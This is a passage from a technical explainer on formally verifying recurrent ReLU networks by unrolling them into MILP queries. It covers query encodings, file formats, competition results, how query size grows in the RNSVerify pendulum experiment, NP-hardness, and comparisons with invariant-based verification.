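If s_t = 0, the constraint on h_t becomes h_t ≥ 0, which already holds. For an output y_t that can be negative, with lower bound L and threshold c, the constraint is y_t ≥ L + (c − L)·s_t.

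The network can also encode the disjunction. Ehlers suggests adding an output neuron that is non-negative exactly when the condition holds. Bollig gives a small ReLU network for the maximum of two numbers, based on max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. At least one of h_1 and h_2 reaches 5 exactly when their maximum does, so adding one ReLU to output that maximum lets a verifier that accepts only one inequality on one output handle the query.

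The negation of "the output reaches 5 at some step" is simpler because it requires both h_1 < 5 and h_2 < 5, which needs no extra binary variables. MILP solvers accept only non-strict inequalities, so the query uses h_t ≤ 5 instead. If this query is unsatisfiable, the property is still proved, because any values that satisfy h_t < 5 also satisfy h_t ≤ 5. If it is satisfiable, the solution may have an output of exactly 5, which does not violate the property.

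### Checking the answer

A satisfiable answer is easy to check by running the returned inputs x_1, …, x_T through the original recurrent network and seeing whether the bad condition holds. Because this check uses the original network rather than the unrolled copy, it would also expose a false counterexample caused by an error in the unrolling, such as clipped pass-through nodes.

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, does the same with feed-forward networks. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), this effectively changed the question, so one tool could prove a property and another could "refute" it, with both answers counting as correct. The organisers therefore required the input to satisfy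 the specification exactly in 2026. If the recomputed output missed its constraints by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but its answer no longer counted as evidence against a tool that had proved the property.

An unsatisfiable answer comes with no input to check, so bugs that produce wrong ones are harder to notice. The competition therefore includes test problems with known answers. One benchmark encodes random logical formulas whose satisfiability is known in advance, and another contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. A new tool, Agate, had 955, which its developer blamed on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. For an unrolled network, the two-step query above is a useful first test. So is a case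 with negative inputs, because treating pass-through nodes incorrectly changes the answer.

### Rounding errors

The constraints describe exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its numbers, and a rounding error in h_1 carries into every later step. If the recurrent weight is 2 and the neuron stays active, the error doubles at each step, so by step 20 it is 2^19 (about 520,000) times as large. The error matters most when later inputs cancel much of the hidden state, because it is then larger relative to the output.

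The solver's own arithmetic can also cause errors. General-purpose SMT solvers such as Z3 use exact fractions for linear arithmetic, but MILP solvers usually use floating-point numbers and accept a "binary" value that is within about 10⁻⁵ of 0 or 1. With u = 1,000,000, a value of d = 0.00001 counts as 0 but still allows h to reach 10, which is another reason to avoid loose bounds. Leaving a margin helps. For example, to show that the output stays below 7, one can try to prove that it never reaches 6.99. The margin must be larger than the combined rounding error, which must be estimated separately.

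### File formats

Most verifiers take one file with the network in ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks, and another with the query in VNN-LIB. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that the first version of VNN-LIB is a subset of the language SMT solvers use for linear real arithmetic. This version can refer to only one network, with one input vector and one output vector. An unrolled network fits this format because its input is a single vector of mT numbers and its outputs at all steps can be combined into a single output vector.

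ONNX can also store a recurrent layer as a single operation, but a verifier may not support that operation, so it is safer to write out the copies as ordinary matrix multiplications, additions and ReLUs. Even then, connections that skip layers can be a problem. For example, the verifier nnenum added only partial support for one common type, residual connections, in 2026. The layered constructions with pass-through nodes are useful for tools with such limits.

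Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, present a version that can describe several networks in one query and declare that two of them are the same file. They give monotonicity and global robustness as uses and do not discuss recurrent networks, but the syntax would also allow one to chain copies of a cell. After a line with the version number, the two-step query could read:

```
(declare-network step1
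  (declare-input  H0 real [1])
  (declare-input  X1 real [1])
  (declare-output H1 real [1]))
(declare-network step2
  (equal-to step1)
  (declare-input  G1 real [1])
  (declare-input  X2 real [1])
  (declare-output H2 real [1]))
(assert (== H0[0] 0.0))
(assert (== G1[0] H1[0]))
(assert (and (>= X1[0] -3.0) (<= X1[0] 3.0)))
(assert (and (>= X2[0] -3.0) (<= X2[0] 3.0)))
(assert (>= H2[0] 5.0))
```

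The line that equates G1 with H1 passes the hidden state from step 1 to step 2. The user would supply an ONNX file of the cell alone, and the verifier would know that both steps use the same weights. Previously, people had to merge the copies into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that merging prevents solvers from sharing bounds between copies and makes the verified file differ from the deployed one, and both objections apply to unrolled networks.

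Declaring variables as `real` allows the verifier to treat the network as a function over the real numbers, which risks missing the effects of rounding. A query can instead use a floating-point type, and the verifier must then account for rounding. The new version also lets a query refer to hidden values inside a network, so a merged file would not need an extra output for every step.

Tools do not have to support all of this and can declare that they accept only single-network queries. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, and tools used the old format when they encountered constructs they did not recognise.

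### Which tools support recurrent networks?

In both the 2025 and 2026 competition reports, the developers of three tools list recurrent networks among the supported types:

- **α,β-CROWN**, which won in both years, supports them in the library that propagates its bounds.
- **PyRAT** encloses the possible values in zonotopes, a type of symmetric polytope, and finished third in both years.
- **NNV** computes sets of reachable values layer by layer, either exactly or with an over-approximation, and finished fifth in both years.

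These are the developers' own descriptions, and the competition results don't test them. Kaulen and colleagues list 25 benchmarks for 2025, and none has a recurrent network. Ladner and colleagues list 30 for 2026 and state the network type for 26, none of which are recurrent. Two of the benchmarks use sequence data without a recurrent network. One predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings with a convolutional network, and the other turns each sentence into a fixed-size vector before classifying it. A high competition score is therefore little evidence of how well a tool handles a cell repeated 50 times.

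Marabou was not evaluated in either year. Jacoby and colleagues used it to answer the feed-forward queries produced by their method for recurrent networks. Unrolling a ReLU network also produces a feed-forward query, so any verifier that supports the unrolled network's operations and connections can take it, whether or not the verifier's developers mention recurrent networks.

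## How fast does the query grow with the sequence length?

A feed-forward verifier can in principle take an unrolled network of any length, so the practical limit is the size of the query. That size depends on the horizon T and on how the copies of the network are encoded. An open-loop query can grow in proportion to T. The closed-loop construction that Akintunde and colleagues tested on a pendulum grows with the cube of T, because it recomputes old hidden states at every step and carries inputs through layers that do not use them.

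### Open-loop queries

With one variable for each number in the network, a query over T steps has:

- T·m inputs;
- T·n pre-activations;
- T·n hidden values;
- at most T·n binary variables, one for each unstable neuron.

Each step also adds n equations for the pre-activations and at most 4n inequalities for the ReLUs. A cell with m = 2 and n = 16 therefore adds at most 50 variables and 80 constraints per step, not counting the constraints on input ranges. The query has at most 400 variables for 8 steps and 4,000 for 80.

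The query grows linearly with the sequence length because neighbouring steps share their hidden-state variables. Jacoby and colleagues also find linear growth. Their unrolling adds (T − 1)·n nodes for a network with n memory units, since the first copy is the original network. The query grows faster with the width of the cell, because W and U together contribute up to n² + nm coefficients per step, which is 288 for the cell above and 1,088 if n doubles to 32.

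Pass-through nodes make the growth quadratic. In a strictly layered network, T − t inputs are still waiting after layer t. Adding these up over all layers gives

(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 1 + 0 = T(T − 1)/2

waiting vectors, each with m entries under Input on Demand and n entries under Input on Start. For T = 8, the 16-unit cell has 128 neurons of its own, plus 56 pass-through nodes with Input on Demand or 448 with Input on Start. At T = 80 it has 1,280 neurons, and the pass-through nodes number 6,320 or 50,560.

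How much these nodes slow the solver depends on their encoding. If a node is a plain equality, such as v′ = v, an MILP solver will normally substitute it away before the search begins. If the encoding treats the node as a ReLU and the value can have either sign, the node adds a binary variable that the solver may have to branch on.

### The closed loop of Akintunde and colleagues

In a closed loop the inputs are no longer free. Let s_0 be the starting state of the environment, o the observation function, τ the transition function and f the function that the recurrent network computes. The system then evolves as

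a_t = f(o(s_0), …, o(s_{t-1})) and s_t = τ(s_{t-1}, a_t).

The action a_t depends on every observation so far, and Akintunde and colleagues build the constraints directly from this definition. To check "after k steps, condition C holds", their Algorithm 1 works as follows:

1. Start with the constraints that describe the allowed starting states.
2. For each t from 1 to k, add the constraints for the observation of s_{t-1}, a new unrolling of length t that takes all t observations and returns a_t, and the transition to s_t.
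3. Add the negation of C for s_k and call the solver. If the constraints are unsatisfiable, the property is true. Otherwise the solution is a run that violates it.

C can be one comparison or several joined by "or", but not by "and". Its negation is then a list of comparisons, which can go directly into the MILP.

To check "C₂ comes to hold within k steps, and C₁ holds until then", the algorithm calls the solver at each state, starting with s_0. It first adds the constraint that C₂ does not hold at that state. If no run satisfies the constraints, every run has already reached C₂ and the property is true. Otherwise, a second call checks whether C₁ fails at this state in any remaining run, which would make the property false. If C₁ holds in all of them, the algorithm adds another step. If a run still has not reached C₂ at s_k, the property is false.

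An example is the formula "the position is at most 0 within 1 step, and at least 0 until then", applied to the earlier point on a line. At s_0, the runs that start above 0 remain, and none of them violates C₁. The first action moves them all to exactly 0, so no run is left at s_1 and the answer is true. The point may move to −4 one step later, but this doesn't affect the answer for this formula.

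The printed pseudocode gives both loops the same range, "0 until k", but the first has to add k transitions and the second has to examine k + 1 states, so a reimplementation needs different bounds for the two loops.

### Linear, quadratic and cubic growth

If the network is unrolled again for each action, eight steps require 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the cell, although a run has only eight distinct hidden states. Each copy of h_1 adds its own binary variables.

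These duplicates also weaken the relaxation. All copies of h_1 agree in an exact solution because they come from the same observation. Fractional binary variables let them differ. For the one-neuron network with x_1 = 0 and bounds of [−3, 3], the triangle allows any h_1 from 0 to 1.5. One unrolling could use 0 and the next 1.5, which a single shared variable would rule out.

If each unrolling is also strictly layered, the unrolling for action t has t(t − 1)/2 waiting vectors, so the total over all actions is cubic in the number of actions.

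| What the query contains | Formula | T = 8 | T = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell copies, shared hidden states | T | 8 | 16 |
| Cell copies, new unrolling for each action | T(T + 1)/2 | 36 | 136 |
| Waiting vectors in those unrollings | (T − 1)T(T + 1)/6 | 84 | 680 |

The closed loop does not require the higher growth rates. One can encode h_t once, compute a_t from it, and use the same h_t in the next step, as the recursive encoding of Hosseini and Lomuscio does. They complain that unrolling makes the network "blow up", and *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* repeats the complaint. It is fair for the construction above but would be misleading for an unrolling that shares its states, which needs only T copies of the cell.

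All three rates are polynomial, so they do not change the problem's complexity class. Akintunde and colleagues describe the problem as coNP-complete in slides from a 2019 workshop. This is consistent with the query being NP-complete, because the query searches for a violation and the property holds exactly when there is none.

### The pendulum experiment

Akintunde and colleagues tested the method with their tool RNSVerify on Pendulum-v0, a standard control task from OpenAI's Gym collection in which an agent tries to keep a pendulum upright. The state consists of the angle θ, which is 0 when the pendulum is vertical and negative when it leans left, and the angular velocity θ̇. The equations of motion appear in an earlier paper on agents without memory, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*. With the task's constants, a force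 a changes the state to

θ̇′ = θ̇ + 0.75·sin θ + 0.15·a and θ′ = θ + 0.05·θ̇′.

The sine is not linear, so a small ReLU network approximates the environment. The solver's answers are exact for that approximation, but they hold for the real equations only if the approximation error is small enough. Akintunde and colleagues warn that the effect of this error increases with the number of steps.

The agent is a recurrent ReLU network with 16 hidden units, trained by Q-learning to estimate how good each action is. Its two outputs are the estimates for a force of −1 and a force of 1, and it applies the force with the higher estimate. The starting states are all states with 0 ≤ θ ≤ π/64 and 0 ≤ θ̇ ≤ 0.3, so the pendulum is vertical or leans slightly right, and any initial motion is to the right. The property is that θ > −ε after T steps, so the pendulum has not fallen ε or more to the left. Gurobi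 solved the queries on a laptop processor with 4 GB of memory.

#### Size of the queries

The queries had the following numbers of variables and constraints:

| T | Input on Start: variables | constraints | Input on Demand: variables | constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 336 | 273 | 336 |
| 2 | 736 | 736 | 620 | 766 |
| 3 | 1,455 | 1,806 | 1,055 | 1,306 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 3,101 | 1,590 | 1,971 |
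| 5 | 3,917 | 4,876 | 2,237 | 2,776 |
| 6 | 5,788 | 7,211 | 3,008 | 3,736 |
| 7 | 8,171 | 10,186 | 3,915 | 4,866 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 13,881 | 4,970 | 6,181 |

Repeated subtraction confirms the cubic rate. For Input on Demand, the variable count rises by 347, 435, 535, 647 and so on. These differences increase by 88, 100, 112 and so on, and those increases always grow by 12. A constant third difference means that the counts follow a cubic polynomial. For Input on Start, the third difference is 64. The constraint counts also have constant third differences, 15 for Input on Demand and 80 for Input on Start, except at T = 2, where Input on Start is listed with 736 constraints instead of the 911 that fit the pattern. The 736 is probably a copying mistake, because it is also the number of variables in that row.

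One can go further and work out what the variables are for. This formula reproduces all eight variable counts for Input on Demand:

2 + 207·T + 64·T(T + 1)/2 + 12·(T − 1)T(T + 1)/6.

The third term has 64 variables for each cell copy, or 4 for each of the 16 neurons. The last term has 12 for each waiting vector. The 207 variables per step must cover everything that occurs once per step, such as the environment and the output layer. At T = 8, the cell copies account for 2,304 variables and the waiting vectors, which are the cubic part, account for 1,008. The two would be equal at T = 17.

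If each number in a waiting vector uses 4 variables, as a neuron does, the vector has three entries. The constraint counts are consistent with this, at 5 per neuron and 15 per waiting vector. Akintunde and colleagues describe the input as the pair (θ, θ̇), but Gym's pendulum reports three values, the cosine and sine of the angle and the angular velocity. Their earlier tool approximated both the sine and the cosine, although the equations of motion need only the sine.

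For Input on Start, each waiting vector adds 64 variables, as expected for 16 entries. The counts also include 64 more variables for every layer after the first in each unrolling, as if each of those layers carried one unnecessary vector. At T = 8, these extra variables total 1,792.

If the formulas hold for longer horizons, the choice of construction soon matters more than anything else about the query. The first two rows below use the same query size per neuron and per step, but the experiment did not include those constructions.

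| Construction | Variables, T = 8 | Variables, T = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hidden states | 2,170 | about 13,600 |
| New unrollings, no pass-through nodes | 3,962 | about 92,000 |
| Input on Demand | 4,970 | about 342,000 |
| Input on Start | 11,130 | about 1.5 million |

A number waiting in a pass-through node adds as many variables to the query as a neuron does, which suggests that RNSVerify encodes pass-through nodes as ReLUs. If so, it would wrongly set negative observations to zero. This evidence is only circumstantial, since the tool could create the same number of variables and still constrain them differently.

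#### Solving times

Each timing cell below gives Gurobi's time in seconds for Input on Start, then for Input on Demand. The second column gives the lowest angle that any controller limited to forces of −1 and 1 could reach. These angles follow from the equations of motion and are not from the paper.

| T | Lowest possible θ | ε = π/10 (0.314) | ε = π/30 (0.105) | ε = π/50 (0.063) | ε = π/70 (0.045) |
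|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.008 | 0.056 / 0.004 | 0.067 / 0.012 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.014 / 0.014 |
| 2 | −0.023 | 0.052 / 0.060 | 0.179 / 0.114 | 0.138 / 0.244 | 0.197 / 0.253 |
| 3 | −0.046 | 0.372 / 0.247 | 0.904 / 1.068 | 5.794 / 6.092 | 0.552 / 0.125 |
| 4 | −0.079 | 2.578 / 2.176 | 7.222 / 5.359 | 0.378 / 0.182 | 0.368 / 0.198 |
| 5 | −0.123 | 20.57 / 10.04 | 31.07 / 0.293 | 0.748 / 0.317 | 0.663 / 0.294 |
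| 6 | −0.178 | 73.97 / 13.99 | 3.264 / 0.367 | 31.07 / 0.357 | 23.99 / 0.359 |
| 7 | −0.248 | 54.30 / 31.93 | 96.54 / 0.497 | 116.8 / 0.488 | 207.8 / 0.478 |
| 8 | −0.334 | 693.2 / 0.689 | 294.9 / 0.660 | 239.8 / 0.696 | 243.3 / 0.703 |

The times show no obvious order until the true properties are separated from the false ones. A smaller angle, a smaller velocity and a push to the left each make the next angle and velocity smaller, so no run can fall further left than one that starts at (0, 0) and applies −1 at every step. Wherever this run stays above −ε, the property is true for any such controller if the approximation of the environment is accurate enough. This covers 16 of the 32 cells: all of the first two rows, three cells at T = 3, two at T = 4, and only ε = π/10 for T = 5 to 7.

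In the other 16 cells, whether the property holds depends on the agent. Akintunde and colleagues describe one of these cells, T = 3 with ε = π/70, where RNSVerify reported the property false. Its counterexample is the worst run, in which the agent starts from (0, 0) and applies −1 three times, bringing the angle to −0.046. If the agent keeps pushing left after that, the other 15 properties are also false.

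The times for Input on Demand fit this reading closely. Gurobi took at most 0.703 seconds in each of the 16 cells where the result depends on the agent. For ε = π/10, the time rises from 0.247 seconds at T = 3 to 31.93 seconds at T = 7 in the cells where the property must be true, then drops to 0.689 seconds at T = 8, where the worst run first passes the threshold. The solver can stop as soon as it finds one run that violates a false property, but it must exclude every case to prove a true one.

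Input on Start was slow even where a counterexample probably exists. At T = 8 it took between 240 and 693 seconds, and for ε = π/10 it took about 1,000 times as long as Input on Demand. Among the true properties, its time did not always increase with T. For ε = π/10, the query took 74 seconds at T = 6 and 54 seconds at T = 7.

Akintunde and colleagues write that Input on Demand performs better in all cases, but it was slower in five cells (three at T = 2 and two at T = 3) and equal in two at T = 1. It was slower by less than 0.3 seconds each time, and it was always faster from T = 4 on, so preferring it overall is still justified. Their statement that the tool "scales well with the number of steps" is harder to defend, because the fast times at T = 8 are probably for false properties, and they note in their own workshop slides that performance degrades as paths get longer. In *Verification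 of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) later timed RNSVerify on a speaker-recognition network and also found it slow on longer sequences.

The experiment is also weak evidence about the controller. Any property that the physics guarantees would hold even for an agent that always pushed the pendulum over, so proving such a property shows nothing about what the network learned. The counterexample at T = 3 is more informative, if the original network reproduces it.

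For the true properties with ε = π/10, the Input on Demand query grew 3.7-fold between T = 3 and T = 7, while its solving time grew about 130-fold. Removing the cubic growth in query size would not by itself stop solving time from growing faster than the query. The 2018 tool for agents without memory needed only one copy of its network per step, and its pendulum queries grew linearly, by about 973 variables and 1,214 constraints per step. Gurobi's solving time still rose from 0.06 seconds for one step to between 77 and 150 seconds for eight, with the same starting states but a different property.

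## Why can solving time grow much faster than the query?

Each extra step adds a fixed number of variables to an unrolled query that shares its hidden states, so the query grows linearly. But each unstable neuron in that step can double the number of cases, so the solver's work can grow exponentially.

An activation pattern specifies whether each unstable neuron passes on its pre-activation or outputs zero. With u unstable neurons, there are up to 2^u patterns. Once we fix a pattern, every ReLU becomes linear, and a linear program can determine whether any allowed input follows the pattern and violates the property. A solver could therefore settle any query by trying all the patterns.

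Suppose two neurons are unstable at every step. Ten steps then give 2^20 patterns, about a million, which a solver checking a thousand patterns per second would finish in 17 minutes. Twenty-five steps give 2^50 patterns, which would take the same solver about 36,000 years, although the query is only 2.5 times as large. Real solvers are much faster because one relaxation or conflict clause can exclude many patterns at once. 2^u is an upper bound on the number of patterns to exclude, and a poor predictor of how long a particular query will take.

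### What NP-completeness says

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is also NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Katz and colleagues first claimed in *Reluplex* (2017) that ReLU verification is NP-complete. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). The original proof used the violating input as the certificate, but an input consists of real numbers, and nothing in the proof limited how many digits they might need. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead. Given the pattern, the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. It also follows that if a violating input exists, at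 least one has a reasonable number of digits.

For the other half of the proof, Sälzer and Lange encode 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. They show that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and also when all weights and biases are zero, a single negative value or a single positive value. A recurrent query can therefore be hard at T = 1 if the cell is wide enough. But they note that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. The same argument works if only the number of *unstable* ReLUs is bounded, since the others are already linear.

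Unrolling a small cell makes the network deeper rather than wider, and in an open loop it also adds inputs. A query with few inputs can be much easier to solve. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, maximised networks with three inputs and one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs by checking the intersections of 8,436 combinations of planes, which include the maximum, instead of all 2^32 (over four billion) conceivable activation patterns. An open-loop query has mT inputs, so it loses this advantage as T grows. A deterministic closed loop keeps the advantage because only the starting state is free, but the number of layers still increases.

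*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) suggests that the number of inputs and the number of layers both matter. It proves that deciding whether a ReLU network with two or more layers can give a positive output is hard in terms of the number of inputs. Under standard assumptions, this rules out algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the network's size apart from a factor that depends only on the number of inputs. It also gives hardness results in terms of the number of layers when the number of inputs is constant. These theorems concern general networks, whose layers can have different weights. An unrolled network repeats the same weights, so the theorems don't directly show that a fixed cell becomes hard to verify as T grows.

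### Why the worst case is a poor forecast

NP-completeness concerns the hardest queries, but their difficulty does not seem to depend on exact coincidences between weights, which a trained network might never have. Soltanalian adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 to every weight and bias, then rounds and clips the results. Even then, no exact verifier can have polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently.

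The proof starts from a formula with m clauses and builds a network with four ReLUs per clause. The network's maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. Soltanalian uses formulas that are either satisfiable or leave at least a tenth of the clauses false under every assignment, and it is NP-hard to tell which. The maximum is then either m/3 or at most 3m/10, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. The noise's total effect also grows in proportion to m but stays smaller than the margin, and it changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

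Soltanalian still starts from networks that an adversary built from logical formulas, and does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

Difficulty varies widely in practice. According to the survey *SoK* (2020), some complete methods can verify networks with several thousand neurons, even though their worst-case running time is exponential. But *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to one input of a network with 300 neurons.

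The number of unstable neurons predicts solving time better than the total number of neurons does. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compares two image classifiers with the same architecture but different training. In one, on average only 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs were possibly unstable, and verifying an image took 3.5 seconds. The other took about a hundred times as long. The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully explain solving time, since *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) reports that some queries took a long time despite having few binary variables.

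### From wider bounds to more branching

If the allowed set contains only one input, every pre-activation has a single value and no neuron is unstable. As the set widens, more pre-activation intervals include both negative and positive values. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) describes the number of unstable neurons as a step function of the width, which jumps whenever another interval crosses zero.

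In a recurrent network, this process feeds on itself:

1. Wide bounds on h_{t-1} give wide bounds on z_t.
2. More of the intervals for z_t cross zero, so more neurons need a binary variable.
3. The relaxation replaces each of these neurons with a triangle, whose area is −l·u/2. This area grows with both bounds, so the relaxation gets weaker.
4. The relaxation allows values of h_t that the network can't produce, and these enter the equations for z_{t+1}.
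5. The solver can exclude fewer cases without branching.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, counted unstable ReLUs in a small closed loop. One recurrent network with 4 hidden units imitated a system of two carts connected by springs and dampers, and another with 8 imitated its controller. When the loop started from a small box of positions and velocities, it had 3, 5, 6 and 9 unstable ReLUs for steps 2 to 5. Their exact description of the reachable states needs one binary variable for each unstable ReLU, so it grew by only six binary variables between steps 2 and 5, but the number of possible on/off patterns rose from 8 to 512.

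Error from the triangles also accumulates over longer sequences. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* tested a verifier that tries linear bounds first and splits a limited number of neurons if the bounds fail. For ReLU networks with 64 hidden units, splitting completed 32 of 50 failed proofs for 8-step sequences, but only 12 of 50 for 32-step sequences. A fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the error when more steps contribute to it.

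Tighter bounds can greatly reduce branching. On one benchmark in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), tightening the bounds during the search reduced the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million. The time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds, presumably because the tightening itself takes time.

### Neurons that only look unstable

Some neurons are unstable only because the computed bounds are too wide. A cell with two hidden units and no input is enough to show this:

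h_t = ReLU(W h_{t-1} + b), with W = [[0.8, −0.6], [0.6, 0.8]] and b = (4, −2).

Let each coordinate of h_0 lie within 0.5 of 5. The centre (5, 5) is a fixed point, because W sends it to (1, 7) and adding b gives (5, 5). W rotates any deviation from the centre by about 37 degrees without changing its length. The starting points furthest from the centre are the corners of the box, at a distance of 0.5·√2 ≈ 0.71. Both pre-activations therefore stay above about 4.29, so both neurons are active at every step.

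Interval arithmetic doesn't capture this. If each coordinate can deviate from 5 by up to r, it bounds the deviation of each pre-activation by 0.8r + 0.6r = 1.4r, so the box gets 1.4 times wider at each step.

| Step | True largest deviation | Deviation allowed by intervals | Interval for each pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | [4.30, 5.70] |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.98 | [4.02, 5.98] |
| 3 | 0.64 | 1.37 | [3.63, 6.37] |
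| 4 | 0.69 | 1.92 | [3.08, 6.92] |
| 5 | 0.54 | 2.69 | [2.31, 7.69] |
| 6 | 0.71 | 3.76 | [1.24, 8.76] |
| 7 | 0.59 | 5.27 | [−0.27, 10.27] |

The intervals are exact for one step. The possible states then form a tilted square, but interval arithmetic replaces this square with the smallest upright box around it. The corners of the box contain states the network can't reach, and the next step rotates them along with the reachable ones.

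At step 7, both intervals cross zero, so the bounds wrongly mark both neurons as unstable. The error then grows quickly. The triangle at step 7 has an area of about 1.4, but at step 8 the intervals are roughly [−2.2, 12.2] and [−2, 12.4], and the triangles have areas of about 13 and 12. For a pre-activation of 5, the triangle allows an output of up to 5.14 at step 7 and about 6 at step 8.

Both neurons still look unstable at every later step. For T = 20, this gives 28 binary variables and 2^28 (about 268 million) patterns, although the network only ever follows one.

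A good MILP solver would not need to try them all. Suppose it has to prove that the first hidden value is at least 4 at step 20, and it branches on the neurons in order of time. The equations for the first six steps are still exact, so they force z_7 to be at least 4.29, and the solver can immediately rule out the case where that neuron outputs zero. It can do the same at each later step once it has fixed the earlier neurons as active, so it needs at most 57 linear programs. If it starts with later neurons instead, the loose triangles for the earlier neurons may prevent it from ruling out impossible cases. Better bounds, such as those obtained by expressing each hidden value as a linear function of h_0, would avoid the problem entirely.

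The one-neuron network h_t = ReLU(h_{t-1} + x_t), with inputs in [−3, 3], is different because its neuron really can be active or inactive at every step. At step t, the pre-activation is −3 if every input so far is −3, and 3t if every input so far is 3, so no correct bounds can exclude either sign. All 2^T activation patterns over T steps can occur, because a small positive input makes the neuron active and an input of −3 makes it output zero as long as the stored total is below 3.

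Yet the query about reaching 16 within five steps needs no branching. All 32 patterns are possible, but the upper bound of 15 rules out a violation in all of them. The number of real patterns therefore predicts the solver's work no better than the number of apparent ones. That work also depends on whether the relaxation is tight in the direction that the property tests.

### Unrolling against invariants in speaker recognition

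Jacoby and colleagues compared unrolling with a method that avoids copying the cell. Their tool, RnnVerify, looks for an invariant, a statement about the hidden state that is true at the start and remains true after every step. Its invariants bound each hidden value by a multiple of the number of steps completed. For the one-neuron network, a suitable invariant is h_{t-1} ≤ 3(t − 1), and the tool uses it in two queries:

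1. If h_{t-1} ≤ 3(t − 1) and x_t is in [−3, 3], can h_t exceed 3t? The answer is no, and the bound is true at the start because h_0 = 0, so the invariant holds at every step.
2. If t is between 1 and 5 and the invariant holds, can the output reach 16? The answer is again no, which proves the property.

Each query contains one copy of the cell and treats t as an ordinary input, so raising the horizon changes a number in the query but not its size.

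The comparison used a small speaker-recognition network with a single hidden layer. The authors trained it separately because RNSVerify, the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues, could not handle their larger networks. They picked 25 random input vectors with 40 entries each and repeated each vector at every step to form a sequence. For every T from 2 to 20, they checked whether changing each entry by up to 0.01 at each step could let the speaker with the second-highest score catch up with the highest-scoring one at the last step.

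Both tools proved the property in every case, but RNSVerify's average time rose much more steeply with T. In a separate query on the same network with T = 180, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify timed out after 24 hours.

This is strong evidence that RNSVerify scales badly on true properties, but weaker evidence about unrolling in general. If RNSVerify used Input on Demand, the layered network for T = 180 would have carried 40 numbers for each of 16,110 waiting vectors, or 644,400 avoidable numbers. The experiment doesn't separate any time added by this construction from the time spent searching through activation patterns.

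RnnVerify is fast, but its invariant also allows hidden states that the network can't reach, so a satisfiable answer to the second query may be a false alarm. The tool then tries to tighten the invariant, and if that doesn't help, the result is inconclusive.

Jacoby and colleagues ran RnnVerify on six larger networks, each with about 220 neurons. These had one or two recurrent layers, followed by five ordinary layers of 32 neurons and an output for each of 20 speakers. They tested each network on 25 inputs at 19 horizons, for a total of 2,850 queries. RnnVerify finished all of them, with a median time of 5.39 seconds and a maximum of 5,701 seconds. It proved 1,919, or 67 percent, and left 931 inconclusive.

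The overall percentage hides large differences between the networks. The table below gives the number of properties proved.

| Units in the recurrent layers | T = 2 (of 25) | T = 5 (of 25) | T = 10 (of 25) | T = 20 (of 25) | All horizons (of 475) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 329 |
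| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 |

Almost half of the proofs come from the two networks with two units per recurrent layer. The success rate is 51 percent for the other four networks and 13 percent for the network with eight units. Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline over time to the form of the invariants, whose bounds widen in proportion to t even though the actual hidden values usually don't grow much.

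A "proved" result also doesn't establish full robustness, because the query compares the top speaker only with the runner-up, and a third speaker might still score higher than both.

Nobody knows how many of the 931 inconclusive properties are false. An exact solver could in principle decide each of them, and some of the queries look small enough to try. For the network with eight recurrent units, RnnVerify proved only 5 of 25 properties at T = 3. Unrolling that network over three steps gives 24 recurrent neurons, plus the 160 in the ordinary layers, which are needed only at the last step. Complete verifiers have handled much larger networks, but they might not finish here.

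### Why a satisfiable query can be quick

To show that a property is false, a solver needs only one activation pattern that contains a violation, and checking that pattern takes one linear program.

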